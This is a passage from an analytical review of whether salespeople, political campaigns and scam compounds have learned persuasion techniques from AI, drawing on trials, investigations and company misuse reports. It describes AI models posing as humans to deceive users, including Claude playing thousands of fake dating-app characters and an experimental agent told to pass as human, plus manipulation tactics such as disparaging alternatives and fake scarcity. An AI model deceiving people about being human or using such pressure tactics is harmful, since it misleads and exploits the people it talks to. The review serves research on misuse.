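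*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compares an AI with human sales staff, using real customers. From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly split their 14.8 million visitors into groups. Some visitors saw no sales chatbot. Others could chat with Javo, an AI sales agent trained on 4.6 million shopping conversations, and others with a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model. On 20 of the sites, some visitors were offered the site's usual human staff instead.

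Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Customers were about equally satisfied. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person, or about 53 cents and $30 per successful conversation. At those prices, a manager would have little reason to pay for teaching people to sell like Javo.

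Javo also told visitors at the start that it was an AI. In a 2019 field experiment that Tannenbaum cites, chatbots sold loan renewals as well as proficient workers did, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when customers learned they were talking to a machine. If disclosure still hurt sales that much, laws requiring it would give firms a strong reason to keep human sellers.

Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, and many of the websites came through its network of clients and agencies. The paper reports no study registration, independent statistical review or outside ethics approval. The margin by which Javo could do worse than the human staff and still count as equivalent is 10% in the plan but 7% in the results, although the result passes either one.

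Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile as well. Javo produced 21.6% more purchases and leads than the GPT-5.2 chatbot among people who chatted, and 16.9% more revenue across all visitors. Only about 8% of visitors chatted, and the two chatbots looked identical until someone wrote to them. For both figures to be right, those 8% would have to account for nearly 80% of all revenue, or Javo's customers would have to have spent much more per order. Combined with Javo's 10% gain over having no chatbot, the figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 chatbot lowered revenue by about 6%. This is all possible, but an independent trial should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

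If the results are roughly right, human staff have little to learn from Javo. Tannenbaum used an AI model to check the conversations for four standard sales habits, and compared its labels with those of human coders on a sample.

| Share of conversations in which the seller ... | Javo | GPT-5.2 chatbot | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| asked about needs before recommending anything | 82% | 61% | 81% |
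| tied the recommendation to a need the customer had mentioned | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo and the human staff sold in much the same way. The four habits they shared come partly from sales literature dating back to 1988, so training had brought the AI close to what competent people already did. The GPT-5.2 chatbot showed all four less often, even though an experienced sales trainer had written it instructions to ask about needs, answer objections with facts and suggest a next step. Such instructions evidently weren't enough to make even an AI follow them consistently.

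The four habits may not explain why Javo was more successful than the other chatbot. In a later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (2026), Tannenbaum acknowledges that the trial doesn't identify the mechanism. A sales trainer therefore wouldn't know which part of Javo's behaviour to copy.

### Pressure tactics

None of these studies traces a pressure tactic from an AI system to human sales training. They mostly concern better service and ordinary sales skills, and they weren't designed to look for manipulation. Firms also have little reason to publish the scripts and training materials that would contain the evidence.

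In Tannenbaum's trial, neither chatbot was allowed to use pressure tactics such as inventing a shortage or a deadline. Auditors found such tactics in 0.01% of Javo's messages and 0.05% of the GPT-5.2 chatbot's. They also read 1,000 conversations by human staff, but the published comparison doesn't include a figure for them. Being honest doesn't seem to have hurt Javo's performance much. On a test with simulated customers, a version trained without examples of what it mustn't do scored 7.13 out of 10 and the normal version scored 7.01, a difference that could be due to chance.

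The book experiment contains a more promising technique for a dishonest salesperson. Salvi and colleagues found that, besides praising sponsored books, the chatbots added warnings and reservations to the others or described them in flat, unappealing terms. These two habits were the strongest predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, ahead of tailoring the recommendation to the person's tastes. The experiment didn't control when the chatbots used each habit, so this pattern doesn't prove that the habits caused the choices.

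A person could easily use this technique. The elite debaters couldn't produce facts as fast as a chatbot, but a shop assistant needs only a few words to sound unenthusiastic about a cheaper product. Many people who work on commission have surely discovered this already. They could still learn from the experiment that disparaging the alternatives may matter more than praising the product, though Salvi and colleagues didn't test whether that holds for human sellers.

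Call-recording software could also spread a pressure tactic without anyone intending it. Suppose a hotel's best-selling agents tend to say that only two rooms are left, whether or not it's true. Software that measures such phrases would link them to bookings just as it does good questions, and a manager would have to notice the difference to keep the phrase out of the handbook. If the firm counts a sale as soon as the customer pays, it will also miss later cancellations by customers who felt rushed. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after the trial ended, which would make at least some pressure tactics look less profitable.

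## Have political campaigns learned from AI and ranking algorithms?

Companies keep their sales scripts private, but political parties post in public and send fundraising emails to anyone who signs up. Researchers can therefore check whether campaigners changed their style after a ranking algorithm or an A/B test rewarded something new. The longest record is about recommender systems, and much of it concerns a change Facebook made in January 2018.

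### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passively consumed, professionally made content. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, report that the change also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

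The company scored a like at 1 point, an emoji reaction at 5 and a significant comment at 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Ignoring those adjustments, suppose a party posts a photo of a new playground and gets 300 likes and two significant comments, for 360 points. It then posts an attack on an opponent and gets 50 likes, 40 angry faces and 20 significant comments, many of them from people arguing with each other. The attack scores 850 points, although only about a third as many people responded. The feed favoured posts that the software expected to produce such interactions, so the party's next attack would tend to reach more people than its next playground photo.

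The people running a party's page could notice this without knowing the weights. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on what European parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on their opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to Hagey and Horwitz, some European parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

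If these accounts are accurate, the parties learned from an optimized system and then wrote the posts themselves. But a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame an algorithm, and an outside check only partly supports the accounts. In a Washington Post article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the posts of Poland's two main parties. Civic Platform seemed to turn negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking change. Law and Justice's main page became more positive after 2018. Neither pattern matches the internal report, but the report didn't name the party, and Batorski looked only at official pages, while much of the parties' fighting happens elsewhere. The Post's analysis did find that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018. The evidence that the reward for negativity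 changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that these two parties responded to it.

Across twelve European countries, appeals to fear or anger rose from 4.7% of parties' Facebook posts before the 2014 European election to 8% before the 2019 one. Attacks on opponents rose from 5% to 7%. These increases are far smaller than we would expect from the Polish team's estimate, and the ranking change was not the only major event in those five years, which also included the 2015 migrant crisis. Conservative parties, which had hardly used such posts in 2014, accounted for much of the increase. They may have learned from Facebook's engagement figures or copied the nationalist parties, which had already been posting that way.

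*Patterns of Negative Campaigning during the 2019 European Election* coded 8,153 party posts from twelve countries and found fewer negative posts than positive or neutral ones. But users shared the negative posts more, and the paper concludes that users and algorithms did more than the parties to create a negative atmosphere.

The ranking change was big enough for campaigners to notice. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined three changes to the feed between 2016 and 2021, and found that the 2018 change had the largest effect on the proportion of political content in people's feeds. In the United States, total shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats were posting more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted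 Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers thought the ranking change could be responsible but said it was hard to be sure.

Facebook later reversed part of the incentive by gradually cutting the weight of the angry reaction, which reached zero by October 2020. If parties had become negative because of the algorithm, some should have softened afterwards. A spokesman for Confederation, a Polish far-right party that did very well on Facebook, told the Post in 2021 that the party hadn't noticed much impact. A count of many parties' negative posts before and after the cut would be much better evidence than one party's impression.

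Even if the parties' own accounts are right, they learned how to get Facebook to distribute their posts. Anna Sikora, who handled social media for the Polish left-wing party Razem, said that quoting an opponent's stupid statement reached lots of people, while posts without "blood" hardly left the party's own bubble. That reach doesn't mean the attacks changed anyone's vote. A campaigner who leaves Facebook can still write an attack, so in that sense the technique has transferred, but much of its value depends on the ranking software.

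### Likes as a teacher

Individual users may learn a similar lesson from likes and shares. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. When people's outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual, they tended to express more outrage the next day. Doubling this feedback predicted only about 2% to 3% more outrage. The effect could build up if the rewards continued, or it could level off. Users whose networks were already full of outrage responded less to likes and seemed to follow their network's norm instead.

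The tweets alone can't show that likes caused the outrage, because a political scandal might both anger someone for several days and make their followers quicker to press "like". Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 240 people on a mock Twitter, where participants learned to choose outraged posts when these brought more likes. This is good evidence that people can learn from such feedback, but weaker evidence of how much they do so on a real platform, where they also care what their friends and employers think.

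Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022), in *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, looked for the same process among politicians. They used software to score 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress, on a scale of 0 to 100, for how likely a reader would be to find the tweet rude or disrespectful. The average score rose 23%, from 11.8 in 2009 to 14.5 in 2019. Part of the increase may come from ruder politicians replacing politer ones, but individual politicians' tweets also became ruder.

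Uncivil tweets got more likes and retweets, and politicians whose uncivil tweets did especially well tended to post more of them later. Frimer and colleagues established this order with a Granger analysis, which tests whether earlier changes in one thing help predict later changes in another. A third factor could still drive both, and anger at Donald Trump is an obvious candidate. Incivility rose most among liberal Democrats, and reactions to Trump explained most of the difference between them and other politicians. Anger at him could have made Democrats ruder and their followers more likely to like their tweets. Ordinary American users also became 28% ruder over the same decade, but the rise among politicians remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

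The team found no similar rise in uncivil language on the House floor, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. That counts against the idea that members of Congress had become angrier everywhere, though the House's rules on decorum would have restrained them in any case. It also suggests that members mostly didn't apply whatever they learned on Twitter elsewhere.

A later experiment casts doubt on what the likes measured. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) changed how much hostile political content people saw in their feeds. Seeing more of it made people report about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness while using the feed, but the effects were gone by the end of the experiment. In an exploratory analysis, the hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. By contrast, in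 *Negative Sentiment and Congressional Cue-Taking on Social Media*, negative Facebook posts by 2020 US House candidates were associated with more likes, comments and shares.

The two studies used different platforms and definitions, so their results may not conflict. The results may also differ because a post's total likes depend on how many people the software shows it to, as well as on how many of those people like it. A politician who sees only the total can't separate these two effects, and may mistake what the algorithm promotes for what voters like.

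Campaigns that learn from likes can also adopt tactics that lose votes. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology advises politicians against incivility because it catches people's attention but makes them want to hear less from the politician. A campaign that optimized for attention would not see that loss of interest in its figures.

### Fundraising emails

Donations are a better measure than likes, at least for a campaign that needs money. Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign raised most of its online money by email. *The Science Behind Those Obama Campaign E-Mails* (Green, 2012, Bloomberg Businessweek) describes how the staff wrote several drafts and subject lines, sent as many as 18 variations to small groups of supporters, and then sent the winner to everyone else. An email with the subject line "I will be outspent" raised more than $2.6 million. Based on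 the test, the staff projected that the weakest alternative would have raised about $400,000.

The staff learned that casual subject lines did well, and "Hey" was one of the most successful. But they were still bad at guessing which draft would win, even though few people had ever seen so many results. Some techniques also worked only temporarily. Ugly yellow highlighting raised more money until the novelty wore off. The campaign responded by testing constantly. Similarly, writers in the headline tests learned a few rules, but most of the advantage still depended on the testing system.

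Manipulative emails were routine by the 2020 US election cycle. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 campaigns and organizations sent during that cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three were directly deceptive, such as formatting the sender's name so that the message looked like part of an ongoing conversation. The other three included sensational clickbait and pressure to act soon. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics in 5% of emails and the others in 37%.

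The researchers had signed up from different parts of the United States, and comparing the emails they received showed that senders were running A/B tests on these tactics. So campaigns did refine manipulation by testing it, but it is much less clear that they discovered it that way. Somebody has to write a fake reply before a test can show that people open it, and commercial spammers had used that trick for years. The emails also don't show which version of a subject line raised more money, or whether the campaign acted on the result.

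Testing probably taught campaigns how misleading their emails could be and still raise money. A fundraiser may suspect that a misleading subject line will work but worry that supporters will resent it. A test that counts this week's donations shows whether the line raised more money, but it doesn't measure resentment. Other campaigns can then learn the tactic by joining the mailing list, just as Upworthy's rivals could learn from its headlines on Facebook. These campaigns can't see the test results, but they can guess them if a well-funded campaign sends the same sort of message every day for months.

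Some of the harm falls on other campaigns, because a supporter who stops trusting campaign emails stops trusting the honest ones too. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a similar problem with text messages. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texts worked until campaigns overused them. A single campaign's A/B test would miss most of that damage, because both halves of its list are getting too many messages from other campaigns.

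### Cambridge Analytica

Campaigners learned from the responses to their own Facebook and email messages. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 US election, took its best-known idea from published research.

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers to predict traits such as political party and personality. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could identify which was which 85% of the time. It was much less accurate about personality. The correlation between predicted and measured traits ranged from about 0.3 to 0.4, which is enough to find patterns across a large group but leaves a lot of room for error about any one person. Kosinski and his colleagues didn't test whether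 anyone could use the predictions to persuade people.

Cambridge Analytica claimed that it could work out voters' personalities and send each of them the message most likely to move them, such as a frightening advertisement for an anxious person. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, supplied the data through a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz also collected information about the friends of people who took it, and Facebook later estimated that it might have reached up to 87 million users. The firm got the idea from the published papers, but it needed this unpublished data to act on it.

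The strongest evidence for the persuasive step came out a year after the election. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed Facebook advertisements to more than 3.5 million people and matched some of the advertisements to the audience's likely personality. Matching increased clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%. These are relative increases in rare events. The beauty advertisements in the first experiment reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, roughly one for every 8,000 people. Critics also pointed out that Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement within the chosen audience, so the groups compared may have differed in ways other than the message. The experiments measured clicks and purchases, which are very different from changes in how people vote.

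There is little sign that the firm achieved even this. The UK's Information Commissioner investigated it and reported in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly well known and used commonly available technology. The firm's models were probably much less accurate on new people than on the data used to build them, and some of its staff doubted the results. Accounts conflict about whether the Trump campaign used the personality profiles. The firm's claims also look unlikely given the later finding that personal information adds less than one percentage point to a chatbot's persuasiveness.

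The Cambridge Analytica case shows that consultants will quickly adopt published research and sell it before anyone has tested it in an election, but not that the research made them good at manipulation. Their clients couldn't easily tell whether it had, because even those who won couldn't know how they would have done without the consultants.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

In April 2026 Wisconsin elected Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, to its Supreme Court. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a group supporting Taylor, had targeted undecided voters with texts from a chatbot made by the company Convos. The bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. More than 1.1 million people received texts, and over 10,000 (just under 1%) replied.

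Taylor won by a large margin, and the conversations can't have contributed much of it. Even if one in twenty people who replied changed their vote, which would be an excellent result, that would be about 500 votes. The text may have influenced some people who didn't reply, but a human-written text could have done the same. The radio report mentions no comparison with similar voters who got no texts, and without one nobody can tell how many votes the bot won.

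Candidates in November's midterm elections used similar systems. Javaid reports that Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, hoped for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached about half that number by July. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a competitor, said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He also said 5% to 10% of people respond, which would normally mean far more conversations. The figures are consistent if the firm counts only longer exchanges, since 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. All these figures come from companies that sell the service.

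Some campaigns have substituted AI for people in conversations with voters. According to the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, a person nearly always writes and sends the first text, but the AI takes over once a voter answers. Tom Carroll, the head of Convos, describes its product as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". The practice dates back to at least 2023, when the Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* reported that an AI caller named Ashley had phoned thousands of likely primary voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania.

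Campaigns have also used AI to help them write to voters. David Kloiber, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Kentucky, sent tens of thousands of voters letters that AI had tailored to their work, neighbourhood and voting history. Government Technology's *Congressional Candidate Uses AI to Write to Thousands* describes how one recipient, a translator of Euripides, was surprised to find the playwright mentioned in a campaign letter. AI let Kloiber send far more of these letters than a candidate could write by hand.

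Campaigns do get some information back from the bots. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos tells campaigns which questions, concerns and frustrations come up most often. This is useful, but it is mostly knowledge about voters, which campaigns have always gathered through polls and canvassing. To learn a persuasion technique, a campaign would also need to know which answers changed people's minds. A vendor could find out by giving voters different answers at random and surveying them afterwards, but the published descriptions of Convos don't mention such a test.

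The best candidate for a transferred technique is a small piece of advice from Convos, which tells campaigns to open with a single sentence, introduce themselves and then ask a question, instead of sending a long block of text. Because a person usually writes that opening, the advice works just as well for a campaign with no chatbot. Convos may have learned it from its reply rates, but Javaid doesn't report where it came from, and any experienced canvasser could have suggested it.

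In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company's co-founder Andrew Missey also says that some people reply more readily and talk for longer when they know they are texting an AI. He calls this anecdotal. If it is true, human volunteers can't copy this advantage without falsely claiming to be AIs.

### Human canvassers

None of these reports describes a campaign that trained its human canvassers on what a persuasive AI had done. The nearest example is Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, which KSL says used chatbots to organize volunteers. Organizing volunteers is different from teaching them how to argue. Josh Justice, who runs a texting company, thinks it unethical to let generative AI talk to voters but accepts AI as a tool for guiding volunteers.

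The lack of reports is weak evidence that no campaign has tried it. Reporters were writing about bots, and a training session for canvassers would attract much less attention. Santalucia said that clients avoid publicity partly to protect their "secret sauce". Campaigns have also hidden their methods before. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) says that the 2016 Trump campaign publicly scorned data while relying heavily on digital advertising, and that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not come to light until 2027.

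Campaigns would still have had limited reason to do it. Carroll advertises a volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language, and no training course can teach a canvasser to do that. The research on what makes chatbots persuasive was also very new. Hackenburg and colleagues coached their debaters only in 2026, and the coaching produced no clear gain. A campaign manager who read that result in the summer would more sensibly have spent training money on recruiting canvassers or on a bot.

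## Have scammers learned from AI?

Scam compounds are guarded sites, common in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where criminal gangs house workers who defraud strangers online. The gangs train new workers for weeks and give them written scripts. If a manager learned a technique from AI, the manager could add it to the script, and hundreds of people could be using it the next day.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues give the most detailed account of this work in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking, but 30 held other positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

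### How a compound divides the work

The scams in the study combine romance with investment fraud. Many people call this "pig butchering", a name the researchers avoid because it dehumanizes the victims. Workers first message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They chat with the rest for weeks or months, posing as a friend or romantic partner. Once a target trusts the invented person, senior staff take over and steer the target into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

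In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The other 13% handled the final stage, along with management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues based these figures on insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing figures confirmed by personnel officers. They also apply the 87% to scam labour in general, which is a broad claim to base on one division. But 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic handover to other staff.

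Most workers have little say in what they write. They follow playbooks under strict quotas, and one survivor recalled copying and pasting ready-made dialogue. Managers revise the scripts and enforce discipline, often with threats or violence. The final stage depends much more on individual skill. Insiders said it requires workers to improvise and read the victim's emotions carefully.

A technique from AI could therefore spread easily through the early stages, where only the person revising the script has to understand it. The senior staff who take the money would have to learn it themselves.

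### Playbooks that need no AI

*A scammer's guide*, a Reuters investigation (McPherson, Huang and Levine, 2025), examined two manuals that police found in compounds near Manila in 2024. One, nine pages in Chinese, sets out a seven-day plan for defrauding women. The other, 13 pages in English and Chinese, targets men.

The manuals are short but detailed. The Chinese one explains which parts of a false identity should stay fixed and which should change to suit the target. It sorts targets by personality, upbringing and romantic experience, with a different manner for each. It also includes small tasks that get the target used to following instructions, and prepared answers for people who become suspicious or can't withdraw their money. The bilingual manual covers when to give up on someone who is slow to respond and when to pass a target to a senior colleague.

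McPherson and colleagues couldn't establish whether anyone had used either manual. But two former compound workers described similar methods, and one said he had worked from a similar manual.

The article does not mention the gangs using AI to write the manuals. Police found the manuals more than a year after ChatGPT came out, so a chatbot could have helped, but nothing in them required one. The small tasks, for instance, resemble the decades-old foot-in-the-door technique. Showing that AI taught scammers to write this sort of manual would require evidence that the manuals had changed.

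### What compounds use chatbots for

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024. All 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had ruled out Chinese chatbots for fear of government surveillance.

Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025) describes Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a rich investor to try to draw American estate agents into a cryptocurrency scam. He used ChatGPT to write like an American. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used the answer. His bosses supplied a script that set out what should happen on each day of the week. Reuters couldn't verify every detail, but about a dozen other forced workers had given its reporters similar accounts.

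The chatbot gave Okindo fluency and knowledge that he lacked, but his bosses planned the scam. AI companies have found a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) concludes that most of the scammers the company had caught were fitting AI into their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* summarizes OpenAI's February 2026 report in similar terms.

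OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely operated from Cambodia and ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and keep records of their workers' debts and fines. They may have contacted hundreds of people. In their chats, they mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

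OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as scammers do to run them. But the company can see only what happens on its own service, and it has a commercial interest in presenting its product as a minor addition to old crimes. The forced workers have no such interest, and they also describe using a chatbot to help carry out scripts that came from their bosses.

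Most of the uses insiders described to Gressel and colleagues are forms of assistance. In the table, "routine" means at least 75% of the 34 insiders reported the practice, and "emerging" means fewer than 35% did.

| Use of AI | How common | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing or translating a worker's message | Routine | Assistance |
| Drafting a reply from the conversation so far | Routine | Assistance |
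| Sharing prompts that have worked | Emerging | Assistance |
| Drafting replies to several victims at once for one worker | Emerging | Assistance |
| Greeting strangers automatically before a person takes over | Emerging | Substitution |
| Writing scripts for workers to use later | A few remarks | Between assistance and transfer |

The prompt libraries are the closest that scammers in these accounts come to optimizing an AI. Managers collect prompts that have worked well and distribute them to workers. Such a library could in principle also serve as a training manual, but the one example that Gressel and colleagues give only specifies a language and a tone, so it would teach a worker almost nothing they could use without ChatGPT.

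AI-written scripts fall between assistance and transfer because workers can keep using them without the AI. One worker had heard from a supervisor that AI now made scripts easier to write and more convincing.

The best candidate for transfer comes from Okindo, who said that he used ChatGPT to improvise new approaches and that some worked even on people who had already lost money to fraud. This would be transfer if he could have repeated the approaches without the chatbot. But the article doesn't describe them, and the only evidence that they worked is his own impression.

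Account bans could provide a better test. When an AI company closes a gang's accounts, the workers have to work without it for a while, like the customer support agents whose assistant stopped working. If the workers still do better than they did before they had AI, they have probably learned something from it. The gangs may have the figures to check this, but they are unlikely to share them.

AI assistance doesn't guarantee success. The scammers in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) used ChatGPT mostly to translate their chats, and sometimes to write in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Some of their targets recognized the scam or told them to go away, and some of their social media posts got no response at all.

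### Replacing the workers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest large-scale case of AI replacing human scammers, which involved a Chinese studio rather than a scam compound. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, the AI model Claude played over 4,700 invented people who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. Users who ran out of messages had to buy more.

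The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and do other things that Claude couldn't. When these workers chatted by text, a smaller AI model offered them three possible replies and they tapped one. The app therefore used substitution for most of its characters and assistance for the rest. People didn't need to learn anything from the AI in either case. If anything, people supplied the technique to the AI, because the studio had instructed Claude to take each user through a fixed series of stages.

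Scam compounds could presumably do something similar, but Gressel and colleagues heard of none that had automated a whole scam or the long trust-building stage. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, says in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) that gangs also make money by ransoming their workers. One insider's family had paid $40,000. A gang that replaced its workers with software would lose that income, but it would also be harder for police to find.

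### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust with a target. In early 2025 they recruited volunteers from a university and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told to pass as human. Both followed a plan that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

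Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. They also trusted the AI more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.007$).

The difference in compliance is less certain. The percentages correspond to about 10 people who complied with the AI and 4 who complied with the human. Everyone had both partners, so only people who complied with one and refused the other are evidence of a difference. If all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six complied only with the AI and none complied only with the human. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But if one of the four refused the AI, the split becomes seven to one and the probability rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

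The two requests also differed, which could explain part of the gap in compliance. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked people to try a productivity app that its character had supposedly programmed. The researchers varied the requests to avoid raising suspicion, but many people would sooner do a favour for a friend who has made something than download a game.

The human partners were not scammers, either. According to Greenberg, the researchers describe the human as an expert in romance scams, but they report in their paper that the partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training, and texted as part of their normal job. As Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, these partners lacked a scam worker's months of practice and the motivation of someone under threat. Volunteers sent roughly 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which may mean it was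 simply more attentive than a busy employee. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed risked a few minutes on an app rather than their savings.

The AI in this experiment aimed for messages of 10 to 30 words, often sent after a delay of some minutes, so a large volume of facts can't explain its higher trust scores. By contrast, the chatbot that beat elite debaters lost its advantage when researchers made its messages short and slow. Volunteers praised the AI in this experiment as a kind and positive listener. People can listen that way without AI, and the scam manuals already tell workers to give their targets constant attention. The AI seems to have carried out a familiar plan more consistently than the human partners did, which would give scam managers a reason to buy software but few new techniques to teach their workers.

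Newer models may also be harder to use this way. Anthropic told Greenberg that the model in the experiment was no longer available, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers doubt that this figure applies to the friendly stage they studied.

### Typing speed and feedback

Scam workers can paste a victim's message into a chatbot and paste the answer back, so typing speed limits them much less than it limited the debaters. If ten victims write to one worker at the same moment, the last would wait nearly 16 minutes at the debaters' pace of about 95 seconds per reply, but just over three minutes if copying and pasting takes 20 seconds.

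Romance scammers probably benefit more from using the time a chatbot saves to talk to extra victims than from using it to write each victim longer messages. A Burmese man whom a gang had forced to run romance scams told Reuters that ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once. This speed advantage is assistance rather than transfer, because the worker goes back to typing messages himself once the chatbot is gone.

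Scammers also get clearer feedback than most persuaders, because they can see whether the money arrives. That makes it easier to tell whether a new technique works better than an old one.

Qurium's *The Milking* shows how closely a fraudulent business can watch these results. It draws on more than 20,000 hours of leaked phone calls from investment-scam call centres in Georgia and several other countries. Managers recorded calls and screens, coached agents on their pitch and on how pushy they were, and displayed a leaderboard of how much money each agent had taken. Beginners had a human assistant, a senior colleague called a "whisperer", who listened in and told them what to say word for word.

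About one in 14 people who registered with the fake investment platforms made a first deposit. With payments that rare, an individual agent would still struggle to compare techniques. Suppose one script gets 7% of people to pay and another gets 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, someone would need to try each script on

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.07 \times 0.93 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.07)^2} \approx 1{,}350 \text{ people.}$$

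An agent who dealt with 50 new people a month would need four and a half years to test both. The 260 or so workers who handle the early stages in the Myanmar division could do it if each dealt with about ten people.

A reliable comparison of scripts would require assigning them to agents at random, and neither Qurium nor Gressel and colleagues describe a gang that did this. An agent's place on a leaderboard depends partly on luck and on which victims the agent got, so copying the top earner could mislead managers. But managers should notice fairly quickly when a technique makes a large difference, whether it came from AI, a colleague or a film.

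### Do scammers read persuasion research?

None of these sources describes a scammer who read a persuasion study or used its findings. The psychology the gangs teach seems to come from popular culture. One survivor's training included the Enneagram, a system of nine personality types with little scientific support. The Chinese manual sorts women by character in a way that resembles advice from a dating guide.

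This is only weak evidence that nobody in the gangs follows the research. Most of the people Gressel and colleagues interviewed were low-level workers, who wouldn't necessarily know where their managers got ideas. Some gangs employ AI specialists, who probably keep up with technical news. Scammers could also use published research without knowing it, if they ask a chatbot for a more convincing message and its answer reflects studies in its training data.

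A gang that did read the research might not find much to use. The finding that more facts persuade better comes from arguments about policy, while victims of romance scams mostly respond to affection and trust. Techniques for getting people to act are closer to what a scammer needs, but the Chinese manual already contains a version of one of them, starting with small commitments.

Researchers may soon be able to check whether scammers' playbooks have changed. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*, a worker inside one compound sent WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg dozens of scam guides and scripts, along with recordings that WIRED turned into 4,000 pages of chats between workers and their bosses. Researchers could compare the guides and scripts with manuals from before late 2022 to find tactics that appear only in the newer ones.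 The chats might then show whether a manager got those tactics from a chatbot.

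## Does publishing a technique help its users or its targets more?

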